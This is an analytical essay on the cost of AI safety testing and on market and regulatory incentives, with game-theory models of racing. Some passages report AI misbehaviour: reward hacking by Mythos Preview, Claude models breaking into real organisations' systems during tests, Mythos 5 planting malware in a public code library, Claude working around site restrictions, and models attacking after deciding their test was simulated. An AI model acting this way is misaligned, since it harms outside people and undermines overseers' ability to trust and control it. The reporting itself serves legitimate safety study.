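Drawing out a model's full ability has no obvious end. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that developers should train special versions of a model to be as good as possible at a dangerous task and test those, because otherwise they will underestimate what a determined group could do with the model. The essay says that only OpenAI had committed to this, and that there was limited evidence OpenAI was doing it. One commenter, who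 had helped start this kind of testing in 2022, recalled warning at the time that it would be "worse than useless" if such training never became an important part of it. Another pointed out that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better tools around it.

Both commenters have a point, so a developer has to stop at some point and accept that its estimate may be too low. The extra training is most clearly worth the money for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same training.

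Red-teaming also takes a lot of time. People spent 3,000 hours attacking the prototype of Anthropic's chemical weapons filter, which is about a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

### Why testers need both results

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI argue that developers should publish test results from both before and after adding safety measures. They found that most companies published only one or the other. They tested four models to show why both sets of results matter. They had no access to versions without safety measures, so they measured dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

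| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | below 15% |

o1 and Gemini look about equally safe if we compare only how often they complied with the requests. But o1 knows much more chemistry, so it would be more dangerous if someone stole its weights or got around its refusals. Comparing only knowledge would also mislead, because o1 would look as dangerous as GPT-4o, which complied with half of the requests.

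Outsiders trying to measure a closed model's safety tax lack a score for the version without safety measures. A developer that has kept such a version for its weapons tests could supply that score by also running ordinary maths and coding benchmarks on it, at little extra cost. This works only if the version never had safety training. If the developer made it by training the refusals out of a finished model, it may have lost some ability in both rounds of training.

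### Months or days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report cited eight people familiar with the matter and described the tests as less thorough than before. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that the company used to allow months. Windows Central adds that GPT-4's testers had up to six months, and that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

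Suppose that testers take 60 days on average to find a particular fault and are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking. Their chance of finding it within *t* days is

1 − exp(−*t*/60).

The chance of finding the fault is 95% in six months but only 8% in five days. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, which may well be true. If automation makes each day of testing ten times as productive, the chance of finding the fault in five days rises to 57%. To match six months of the old testing in five days, each day would have to be 36 times as productive.

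More computing power can shorten the part of a test that machines do. A hundred runs of 20 hours each take 83 days one after another, but less than a day if the tester pays to run them all at once. Extra computing power helps less when people have to think of a new kind of attack or work out what a strange result means.

Companies can also save time and money in ways that make the results less informative. The Financial Times reported, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI had run the expensive tests, which use specially trained versions of a model, only on older, less capable models. The company also tested "checkpoints", versions of a model saved before its training finished. This lets testing and training overlap, but a former technical employee called it bad practice because the company then releases a model that nobody has tested. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to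 the final models.

Outside testers have little control over how much time they get to test a model. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

### What a delay costs

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. If a developer holds back a finished model while its rivals keep up that pace, the model's loss of relative standing is

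- after 4 weeks: 4 × 14/52 ≈ 1.1 points
- after 12 weeks: 12 × 14/52 ≈ 3.2 points

In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. At the average pace, a 12-week delay would have erased about two thirds of that lead, and a delay of about 19 weeks would have erased all of it.

But progress comes in jumps. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. If Anthropic had tested for four more weeks, Fable 5.2 would probably never have held the record alone.

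The model would still have scored 174, so its ability would have been unchanged. Anthropic would have lost market position, four weeks of sales and perhaps some customers to a rival, which gives a developer a reason to test less.

Releasing a model first can be worth far more than a few index points. In the summer of 2022, when Anthropic had about 50 employees, Dario Amodei held back the first Claude for more safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Amodei's decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to Time magazine.

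The delay was only partly for testing. Amodei also wanted to avoid setting off a race to build more powerful systems, but the race began anyway. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Time, "but it's not totally clear-cut." The delay did no lasting damage to Anthropic's technology, since Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable publicly available AI system when it came out in March 2024.

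### The bill for repairs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, gives unusually specific figures. In February, the company's staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to a "reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no such person. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. These were signs of reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version.

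By spring, Anthropic was creating practice tasks for its models faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system that supplied them. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, including some that were broken, and put those tasks back only after fixing them.

Then, in the summer, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a monitor to block such behaviour. Developers can keep working on the next model while they hold back a finished one, but a pause in training can delay the next model too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases or pausing some training,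 though neither was stopping altogether.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. It began this in April, before it knew of the break-ins, but the move still gives an idea of what it costs to handle models that can attack computer systems. Assuming each engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of their time comes to about $19 million. That is probably small compared with the cost of training. Amodei told Time in 2024 that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that the next models would cost about $1 billion each. The postponed features may have cost Anthropic more than the engineers' time did.

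### What the money buys

Developers usually save money by finding a fault early. Suppose a model picks up a bad habit on day 20 of a 60-day training run. If the developer notices on day 23, it loses three days of training, but if it notices on day 60, it has to repeat 40 days or try to train the habit away. Anthropic, for example, didn't detect an earlier model's tendency to cheat until late in training. Removing broken practice tasks should also make a model more capable, because it learns nothing useful from a task that nobody can solve.

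Testing can also continue after a model is finished but before its public release. OpenAI let some of its staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods, and monitored it closely. The company saw unwanted behaviour that its standard tests had missed. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Developers can fix these before they affect customers, although the number of faults doesn't show how much money the repairs saved or how much harm they prevented.

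Tests of ordinary products can be much cheaper. Singapore runs a "sandbox" that brings companies using AI together with specialist testers. One participant was SEEK, which owns the job site JobStreet. When a candidate opens a job advertisement there, a language model compares it with the candidate's profile and explains how well the two match. The testing company AIDX Tech checked this feature for false statements, offensive content, leaks of personal data, vulnerability to hostile instructions, and bias.

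AIDX used invented candidates and real advertisements. To test for bias, it copied a candidate's profile, changed only the person's race, gender or some other detail, and checked whether the explanation changed. It made about 5,000 profiles for this. It also made 900 reworded profiles of 100 other candidates to see whether the system stayed accurate and consistent. Even so, it did not test for some kinds of bias, including bias against older and disabled people.

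| Work | Days |
|---|---|
| Understanding the product and its requirements | 10 |
| Choosing which industries to cover | 2 |
| Inventing candidates | 3 |
| Building the test data | 15 |
| Analysing results and drafting the report | 10 |
| Setting up a safe copy of the site and connecting the tests (SEEK's staff) | 4 |

The total is 44 working days, plus computing. At an assumed $1,000 a day, the labour would cost $44,000. This is a small expense for a large job site but a serious one for a three-person start-up.

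The testers expect later tests to take less time because they can reuse the invented candidates, the test data and the copy of the site. They haven't measured the saving, but the table gives a rough upper limit. These parts took 22 of the 44 days. If all of them could be reused unchanged, *n* tests would take an average of 22 + 22/*n* days each, or about 26 days each for five tests. The real saving would be smaller, since a changed product usually needs some new tests.

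The testers also found a conflict between safety and usefulness. When the system's controls were too strict, it avoided harmful answers but fell back on neutral or passive ones that helped candidates less. The testers didn't quantify this loss, which resulted from the controls rather than the testing. Over-refusal affects chatbot users in the same way. A company that knows its controls are too strict can loosen them, so in this case a safety test could lead to a more useful product.

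They also warned that developers can mistake a crash for a successful refusal. If a system stops responding when someone sends it a hostile request, it gives no harmful answer, but the same fault could cut off an honest job seeker. Fixing the fault would improve both safety and reliability.

Sharing tests spreads the cost further. AISI and its counterparts abroad belong to a ten-member network that completed its first guide to good testing practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). However, a widely shared test is easier to train for.

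### When the test itself does harm

Testing a model can also hurt other people. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside company that built the exercises had left it open by mistake. In the worst case, Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it.

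The AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, had deliberately given models internet access for its own hacking tests. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in nine runs, and an OpenAI model did so in one. In the most serious case, a person reviewing the code for a real software project recognised the attack and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

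The institute had a reasonable motive for allowing internet access. Real attackers can use the internet, so a test without it may make a model look less dangerous than it is. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admitted that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

Investigating such incidents takes a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, and missed one of the four incidents. It then searched about 481 million. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these, which Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work. The company also agreed to an outside investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks.

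The incidents also delayed other tests. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests in August and could not resume most of its work until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During those weeks, the British government had less of the information the tests provide.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases from tests and from the company's everyday use of Claude. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal effects and were much less severe than the break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern,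 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal tests. According to Anthropic, AISI's hacking tests no longer include open internet access as standard either.

Anthropic has also asked outside organisations to follow new rules when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. They should normally seal the test off from the internet, check the seal before every test and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also make sure the task has a solution, because a model that can't solve it is more likely to look for one outside the test. While the test runs, a monitor should watch for forbidden actions. These precautions are sensible, but they make each test slower and more expensive.

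They may also make tests less realistic. Anthropic recreated the worst incident in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the result to predict their behaviour in the real world.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends treating such attacks as important evidence of a fault, even if the model mentions a simulation. So sealed tests can still find faults, but a pass is weaker evidence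 if the model recognised the test.

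## Does the market reward safer AI, or are rules needed?

Thorough testing takes money and time, and customers can see very little of the result. If they reward developers for it anyway, competition will push companies to test more. Otherwise, companies that test may fall behind unless the law makes their rivals test too. Two events in early 2026 give some idea of how users respond when an AI company's conduct is front-page news.

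### Claude and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let the US military use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February it lost its contract. President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, worth up to $200 million.

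Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States by Saturday, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives daily estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday, compared with an average daily change of 9% over the previous month.

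The 295% rise in removals could still represent a small share of users, because Sensor Tower didn't publish the number of removals. If one user in 5,000 deletes ChatGPT on an ordinary day, for example, a 295% rise means about four in 5,000 did so on that Saturday. ChatGPT's US daily users fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but they were then only 2% below the level of a week earlier. Worldwide, its daily users rose by 3% on Monday, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

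ChatGPT also took first place back from Claude within two weeks, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store* called the backlash "short-lived". The ranking mainly reflects recent downloads, so an app that most interested people already have can lose first place without losing many users.

Some of Claude's gains lasted longer. In card data from about 28 million American consumers, the number paying for Claude grew by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). By the end of May, Claude had 10.3% of the world market for AI assistants and ChatGPT had 46.4%, according to Sensor Tower figures in 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). But ChatGPT had been losing share long before the Pentagon deal. Fortune (2026) put its share of American chatbot app users at 69.1% in January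 2025 and 45.3% a year later. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, stresses competition from Google's Gemini. The size of ChatGPT's lead also depends on the measure. It still had more than four fifths of sessions across six chatbots in September, according to an estimate in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

### Safety, politics or features?

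Claude's popularity was already rising before the break with the Pentagon. Sensor Tower ranked it 124th in the App Store on 28 January. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it was 42nd just before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, and then entered the top ten. Anthropic had also released Cowork, a tool for office work, and its programming tool Claude Code was becoming very popular. BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, says growth in new paying users was especially strong between late January and 26 February. By then the dispute, the advertisements and the new products were all in the news.

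At the time, 9to5Mac attributed Claude's first place to the dispute rather than to a new feature. The dispute probably explains the last few places Claude gained in the ranking, but probably not its earlier climb from 124th.

Users who switched because of the dispute were probably judging the companies' integrity, in Mayer and colleagues' terms, rather than comparing how safe the two products were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company's contract contained the same limits Anthropic had asked for. If so, the companies differed mainly in their behavior, since Anthropic had accepted a loss to keep its limits and OpenAI had taken the contract. Many users were also judging politics. Axios reports that people leaving ChatGPT cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. But not all the praise for Anthropic came from the left. The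 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute who applauded the company for standing up to the government.

*Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be aligned. The surge does show that a company can gain customers by refusing something at a cost to itself. But the Pentagon was a customer too, and it dropped Anthropic over the same refusal. It also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened Anthropic's business with other government contractors until a federal judge temporarily blocked the label.

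The Next Web suggests that a second clash in June, when the government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two strongest models over a disputed jailbreak, also helped Claude with consumers. The card data end in mid-May, so they can't support this.

### Grok and the sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, is also available on his social network, X. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs. It produced thousands of sexualised images an hour, including some of children.

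Grok's share of the American market then rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to Reuters. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Grok's share of Americans who use a chatbot app on a given day rose from 12.0% to 15.2%. Daily downloads roughly doubled to almost 1 million in early January. In Singapore, Grok ranked between 100th and 130th on Apple's chart in October and later rose into the top 25, according to The Star's *Singapore users flocking to Elon Musk’s Grok despite deepfake controversy*.

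Grok's share of daily users had been growing by just under one percentage point a month before the scandal, from 1.6% in January 2025. It gained 3.2 points the following January, more than three times the usual pace. Some people presumably wanted to make the images. Grok also offered an animated companion for sexual fantasies, and 82% of its weekly American users were male. But others may have downloaded it because it was in the news every day, and the figures don't distinguish between the two motives.

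Downloads later fell by nearly 60%, from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. Social Media Today links this to X's decision to restrict some of Grok's functions to paying users. If so, people lost interest because Grok did less for them, not because it had hurt others. Competition probably mattered too. Grok fell from second place among the world's chatbot apps in January to fifth in April, behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, according to Similarweb figures in Aaj News' *Elon Musk’s Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* gives a more favourable figure, a 29% rise in American downloads in the first quarter, but that quarter includes the January peak.

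Governments responded faster than customers. Indonesia and Malaysia banned Grok in January. According to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, three American senators asked the two companies to remove both X and Grok from their app stores. On 15 January, X said that Grok's account on the platform could no longer edit images of real people, although the separate Grok app still could. Demand was rising at the time, so the pressure for this change can't have come from falling sales.

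Most victims of the Grok scandal weren't Grok users, and most of the people Anthropic's refusal might protect aren't Anthropic's users. So customers do sometimes reward a company for protecting strangers. It probably helped that the Pentagon dispute was easy to understand, that it divided people along political lines, and that switching chatbots took a few minutes. The people who deleted ChatGPT in protest may have had little in common with those who downloaded Grok in January. A large market can include both groups, so a careless company doesn't need to win over people who care about safety.

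### What business buyers pay for

Anthropic says that businesses want safe AI, but their purchases are better evidence of what they want than a seller's claims. Economists at Ramp, which provides corporate cards and other payment services, count how many of its customers pay each AI company. The count covers more than 50,000 businesses, all in the United States, according to VentureBeat (2026).

| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
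|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | about 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic's growth sped up before the company broke with the Pentagon. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that Anthropic gained 2.8 percentage points in January. Anthropic gained about five more in February. The dispute may have contributed to the record 6.3-point gain that Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) reports for March, but it can't explain the earlier gains.

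Programming explains more of Anthropic's growth. VentureBeat describes Claude Code as the main driver of that growth among businesses, and says that by February Anthropic was winning about 70% of its contests with OpenAI for first-time buyers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) links OpenAI's missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains in coding and among large companies. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that in October, engineering departments accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

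In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Ramp's economist lists the threats to Anthropic's lead as high costs, outages, usage limits and an incentive to sell customers more expensive models than they need, and does not include a safety failure. Buyers also show little loyalty. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of businesses that pay Anthropic or OpenAI pay both.

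The Grok scandal doesn't seem to have put businesses off for long either. xAI became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February, and by October 6.3% of Ramp's businesses were paying the combined firm's AI arm, up from 4.1% a month earlier. Kharazian expects the AI arm to turn the contest between Anthropic and OpenAI into a three-way race, because it has a strong coding product and a lot of computing power.

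None of this refutes Daniela Amodei's remark that safety is good for business, since payments don't show why anyone paid. Ramp's customers include many technology firms, which might put less weight on a good safety record than a hospital would. But independent data give no sign that businesses choose a supplier for how well it protects outsiders.

### Harm that customers don't feel

Customers protect themselves by leaving a product that harms them, but when it harms strangers, all they get for the trouble of switching is a clear conscience. Many people will occasionally switch for that reason, but most won't investigate every supplier's safety record to do so.

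Rare disasters are even harder for a market to price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company is worth $100 billion and that its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion. The average cost to the world is $1 billion a year. But the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their average loss is only $100 million a year. If a safety measure removed the risk for $500 million a year, the world would benefit but the owners would lose money by paying for it. Even a court order to pay for all the damage wouldn't solve this, because the company would go bankrupt first.

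Customers couldn't close the gap either. The dangerous company has a 99% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and its record would then look the same as that of a competitor that had spent $5 billion on safety and perhaps charged more for its product.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of how competition affects precautions is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

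A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and a win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

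*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, which means that skill can make twice as much difference to the score as dropping all precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
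|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do. More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's skill. When everyone knows every team's skill, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 takes 30% of the possible precautions, and a leader with the second team right behind it takes almost none.

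The model has no customers, and only the winning team gets anything. In the real market, several companies sell AI, release new models every few months and lose business if their products misbehave. Those differences should make the race safer than the table suggests. However, Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else. A company may well care less about harm to strangers than about harm to itself, which would make the race less safe.

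People cut corners on safety in a simple experimental race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either.

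Players did respond to their rivals' behaviour. In the fullest analysis, seeing an opponent play unsafe made the odds of playing unsafe in the next round about 1.8 times as high. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. An unsafe player in this game endangered only themselves, so the results don't show how people behave when strangers bear the risk.

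### A game of testing and skipping

A smaller game shows when a loss of trust is enough to make companies test. Two firms share a market worth 100. Testing costs a firm 10. If both test or both skip testing, they split the market equally. If only one skips, it releases its model earlier and takes 65, while the other gets 35 and has to pay for its tests. Each firm's result depends on what its rival does:

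| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 40 | 25 |
| Firm skips | 65 | 50 |

Each firm earns 25 more by skipping testing, whatever its rival does, so both skip it. Both are better off than if they had both tested, because each saves the 10 that testing costs, and only outsiders are worse off.

Now suppose that customers stop trusting a firm that skips testing, and the firm loses *L* as a result. Testing becomes the better choice only if *L* is more than 25. People who say the market rewards safety have this case in mind, but it requires customers to find out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds discovery to a race model by giving unsafe developers a chance of exposure, after which nobody adopts their product. In the small game, a firm that expects its rival to test would get 65 by skipping if nobody found out and 0 if somebody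 did. It would get 40 by testing, so it should test if the chance of exposure is above 38%, since 65 × 0.62 is about 40. The chance that customers discover a missing safety test is probably much lower than that unless someone leaks it or something goes wrong.

A failure can also damage trust in AI as a whole. Suppose each firm loses the same amount, *D*, whether one firm skips or both do.

| Shared loss *D* | Both test | One skips | Both skip | Stable outcomes |
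|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 each | skipper 65, tester 25 | 50 each | both skip |
| 20 | 40 each | skipper 45, tester 5 | 30 each | both skip |
| 30 | 40 each | skipper 35, tester −5 | 20 each | both test, or both skip |

An outcome is stable if neither firm can do better by changing its choice alone. With a shared loss of 20, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both tested, but each gains by skipping. When the loss is above 25, each firm does best by making the same choice it expects its rival to make. If the rival skips, testing would only add to the firm's costs, because the damage will happen anyway.

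Whether a firm should test then depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to test. If that probability is *q*, testing pays when *q* is greater than 25/*D*. The firm has to be more than 83% sure that its rival will test if the shared loss is 30, but only more than 25% sure if the loss is 100. This assumes that *D* is lost only once, even if both firms fail. If two failures cost twice as much as one, testing always prevents some damage, and a firm should test whenever *D* is above 25.

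American nuclear power companies were in a similar position after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged the reputation of every plant in the country. Within a year they had set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, found that this worked fairly well, partly because the government's regulator backed the institute and could step in if a company ignored it.

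Some philosophers reject the idea that racing is worthwhile. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing raises the risks, that people overestimate its benefits, and that it makes rivals more likely to race. In terms of the game, the paper disputes the payoffs and points out that *q* depends partly on a firm's own actions.

### Promises, shared limits and a lawsuit

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its 2023 safety policy to pause on its own if its safeguards weren't good enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were going ahead. The game supports his reasoning if Anthropic expects its rivals to skip testing, because a firm that tests alone gets 25 instead of 50 and doesn't prevent the shared loss.

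A public promise could still help, because it gives rivals a reason to raise their estimate of *q*. If they need to be 83% sure that Anthropic will be careful, news that it has withdrawn its promise may change their choice. Dario Amodei's "race to the top" relies on the same effect.

According to Time, the new policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This is close to the rule Armstrong and colleagues derived, in which the front-runner can take precautions in proportion to its lead. But leads at the top of the market are small, and Claude Fable 5.2's lasted only about a week.

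On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. An agreement like this could get both firms to test when both would otherwise skip testing. But each firm has to be very confident that the others will comply. If a firm needs to be 83% sure that all four of its rivals will comply, and thinks each one is 95% likely to, the chance that all four comply is only 81%.

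Firms would also need to measure one another's models. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Kaplan replied four days later in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models kept getting more powerful.

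Sharing such figures could either help or harm safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are less careful when they know how close a rival is. But in a later model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms have more trouble keeping to a moderate pace when they can hide what their systems can do. These results are compatible because firms need information about their rivals to check an agreement, but the same information is dangerous when nothing restrains the race. Publishing figures before there is an agreement therefore carries some risk, though the leading companies already know a good deal about one another's models from public benchmarks.

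Competition law is a further obstacle. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

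The subscribers' complaint has some basis. Customers who pay for a chatbot do lose something if its makers agree to improve it more slowly, and companies that wanted to avoid competing could easily claim safety as their reason. American courts have been wary of this defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, even though the society said that cheap engineering would endanger the public. But public statements in favour of a slowdown don't prove that companies agreed to one, so the subscribers will need better evidence. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

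If a law requires every company to test, the companies don't need a private agreement or have to guess what the others will do. But rules don't help in every race. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers that can either pay for safety or move faster and risk a setback. When the race can be won soon, developers that ignore safety tend to win and society is worse off, so there is a case for regulation. In a long race, developers can sometimes do better by acting safely even without rules, and strict rules can stop them from taking worthwhile risks.

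### Do rules make people use AI more?

Article 1 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, says the law is meant to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for risky ones, such as software that screens job applicants. It also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks.

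Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules. In the small game, 3% of the skipper's 65 is about 2, far less than the 25 it gains by skipping. A company like Google has other income that would raise the fine, but the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is a stronger threat, because the skipper could lose its European sales if the Commission finds out.

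Enforcement can make companies more careful even if it leaves the public's trust unchanged. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, object that the law treats AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. Officials and technical experts decide what is acceptable, but the people who have to live with a system may judge its trustworthiness differently. A benefit office could use software that meets every requirement and still face distrust from claimants who have had bad experiences with the office. Laux and colleagues conclude that the EU is overselling what its law can do for trust, and warn that people may trust AI systems more or less than those systems deserve.

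This seems right about the public, and distrust of genetically modified food is a good example, but it matters less for organisations. Hospital purchasing staff may have no feelings about a diagnostic assistant, but they may find a legal certificate very useful when they have to justify buying one.

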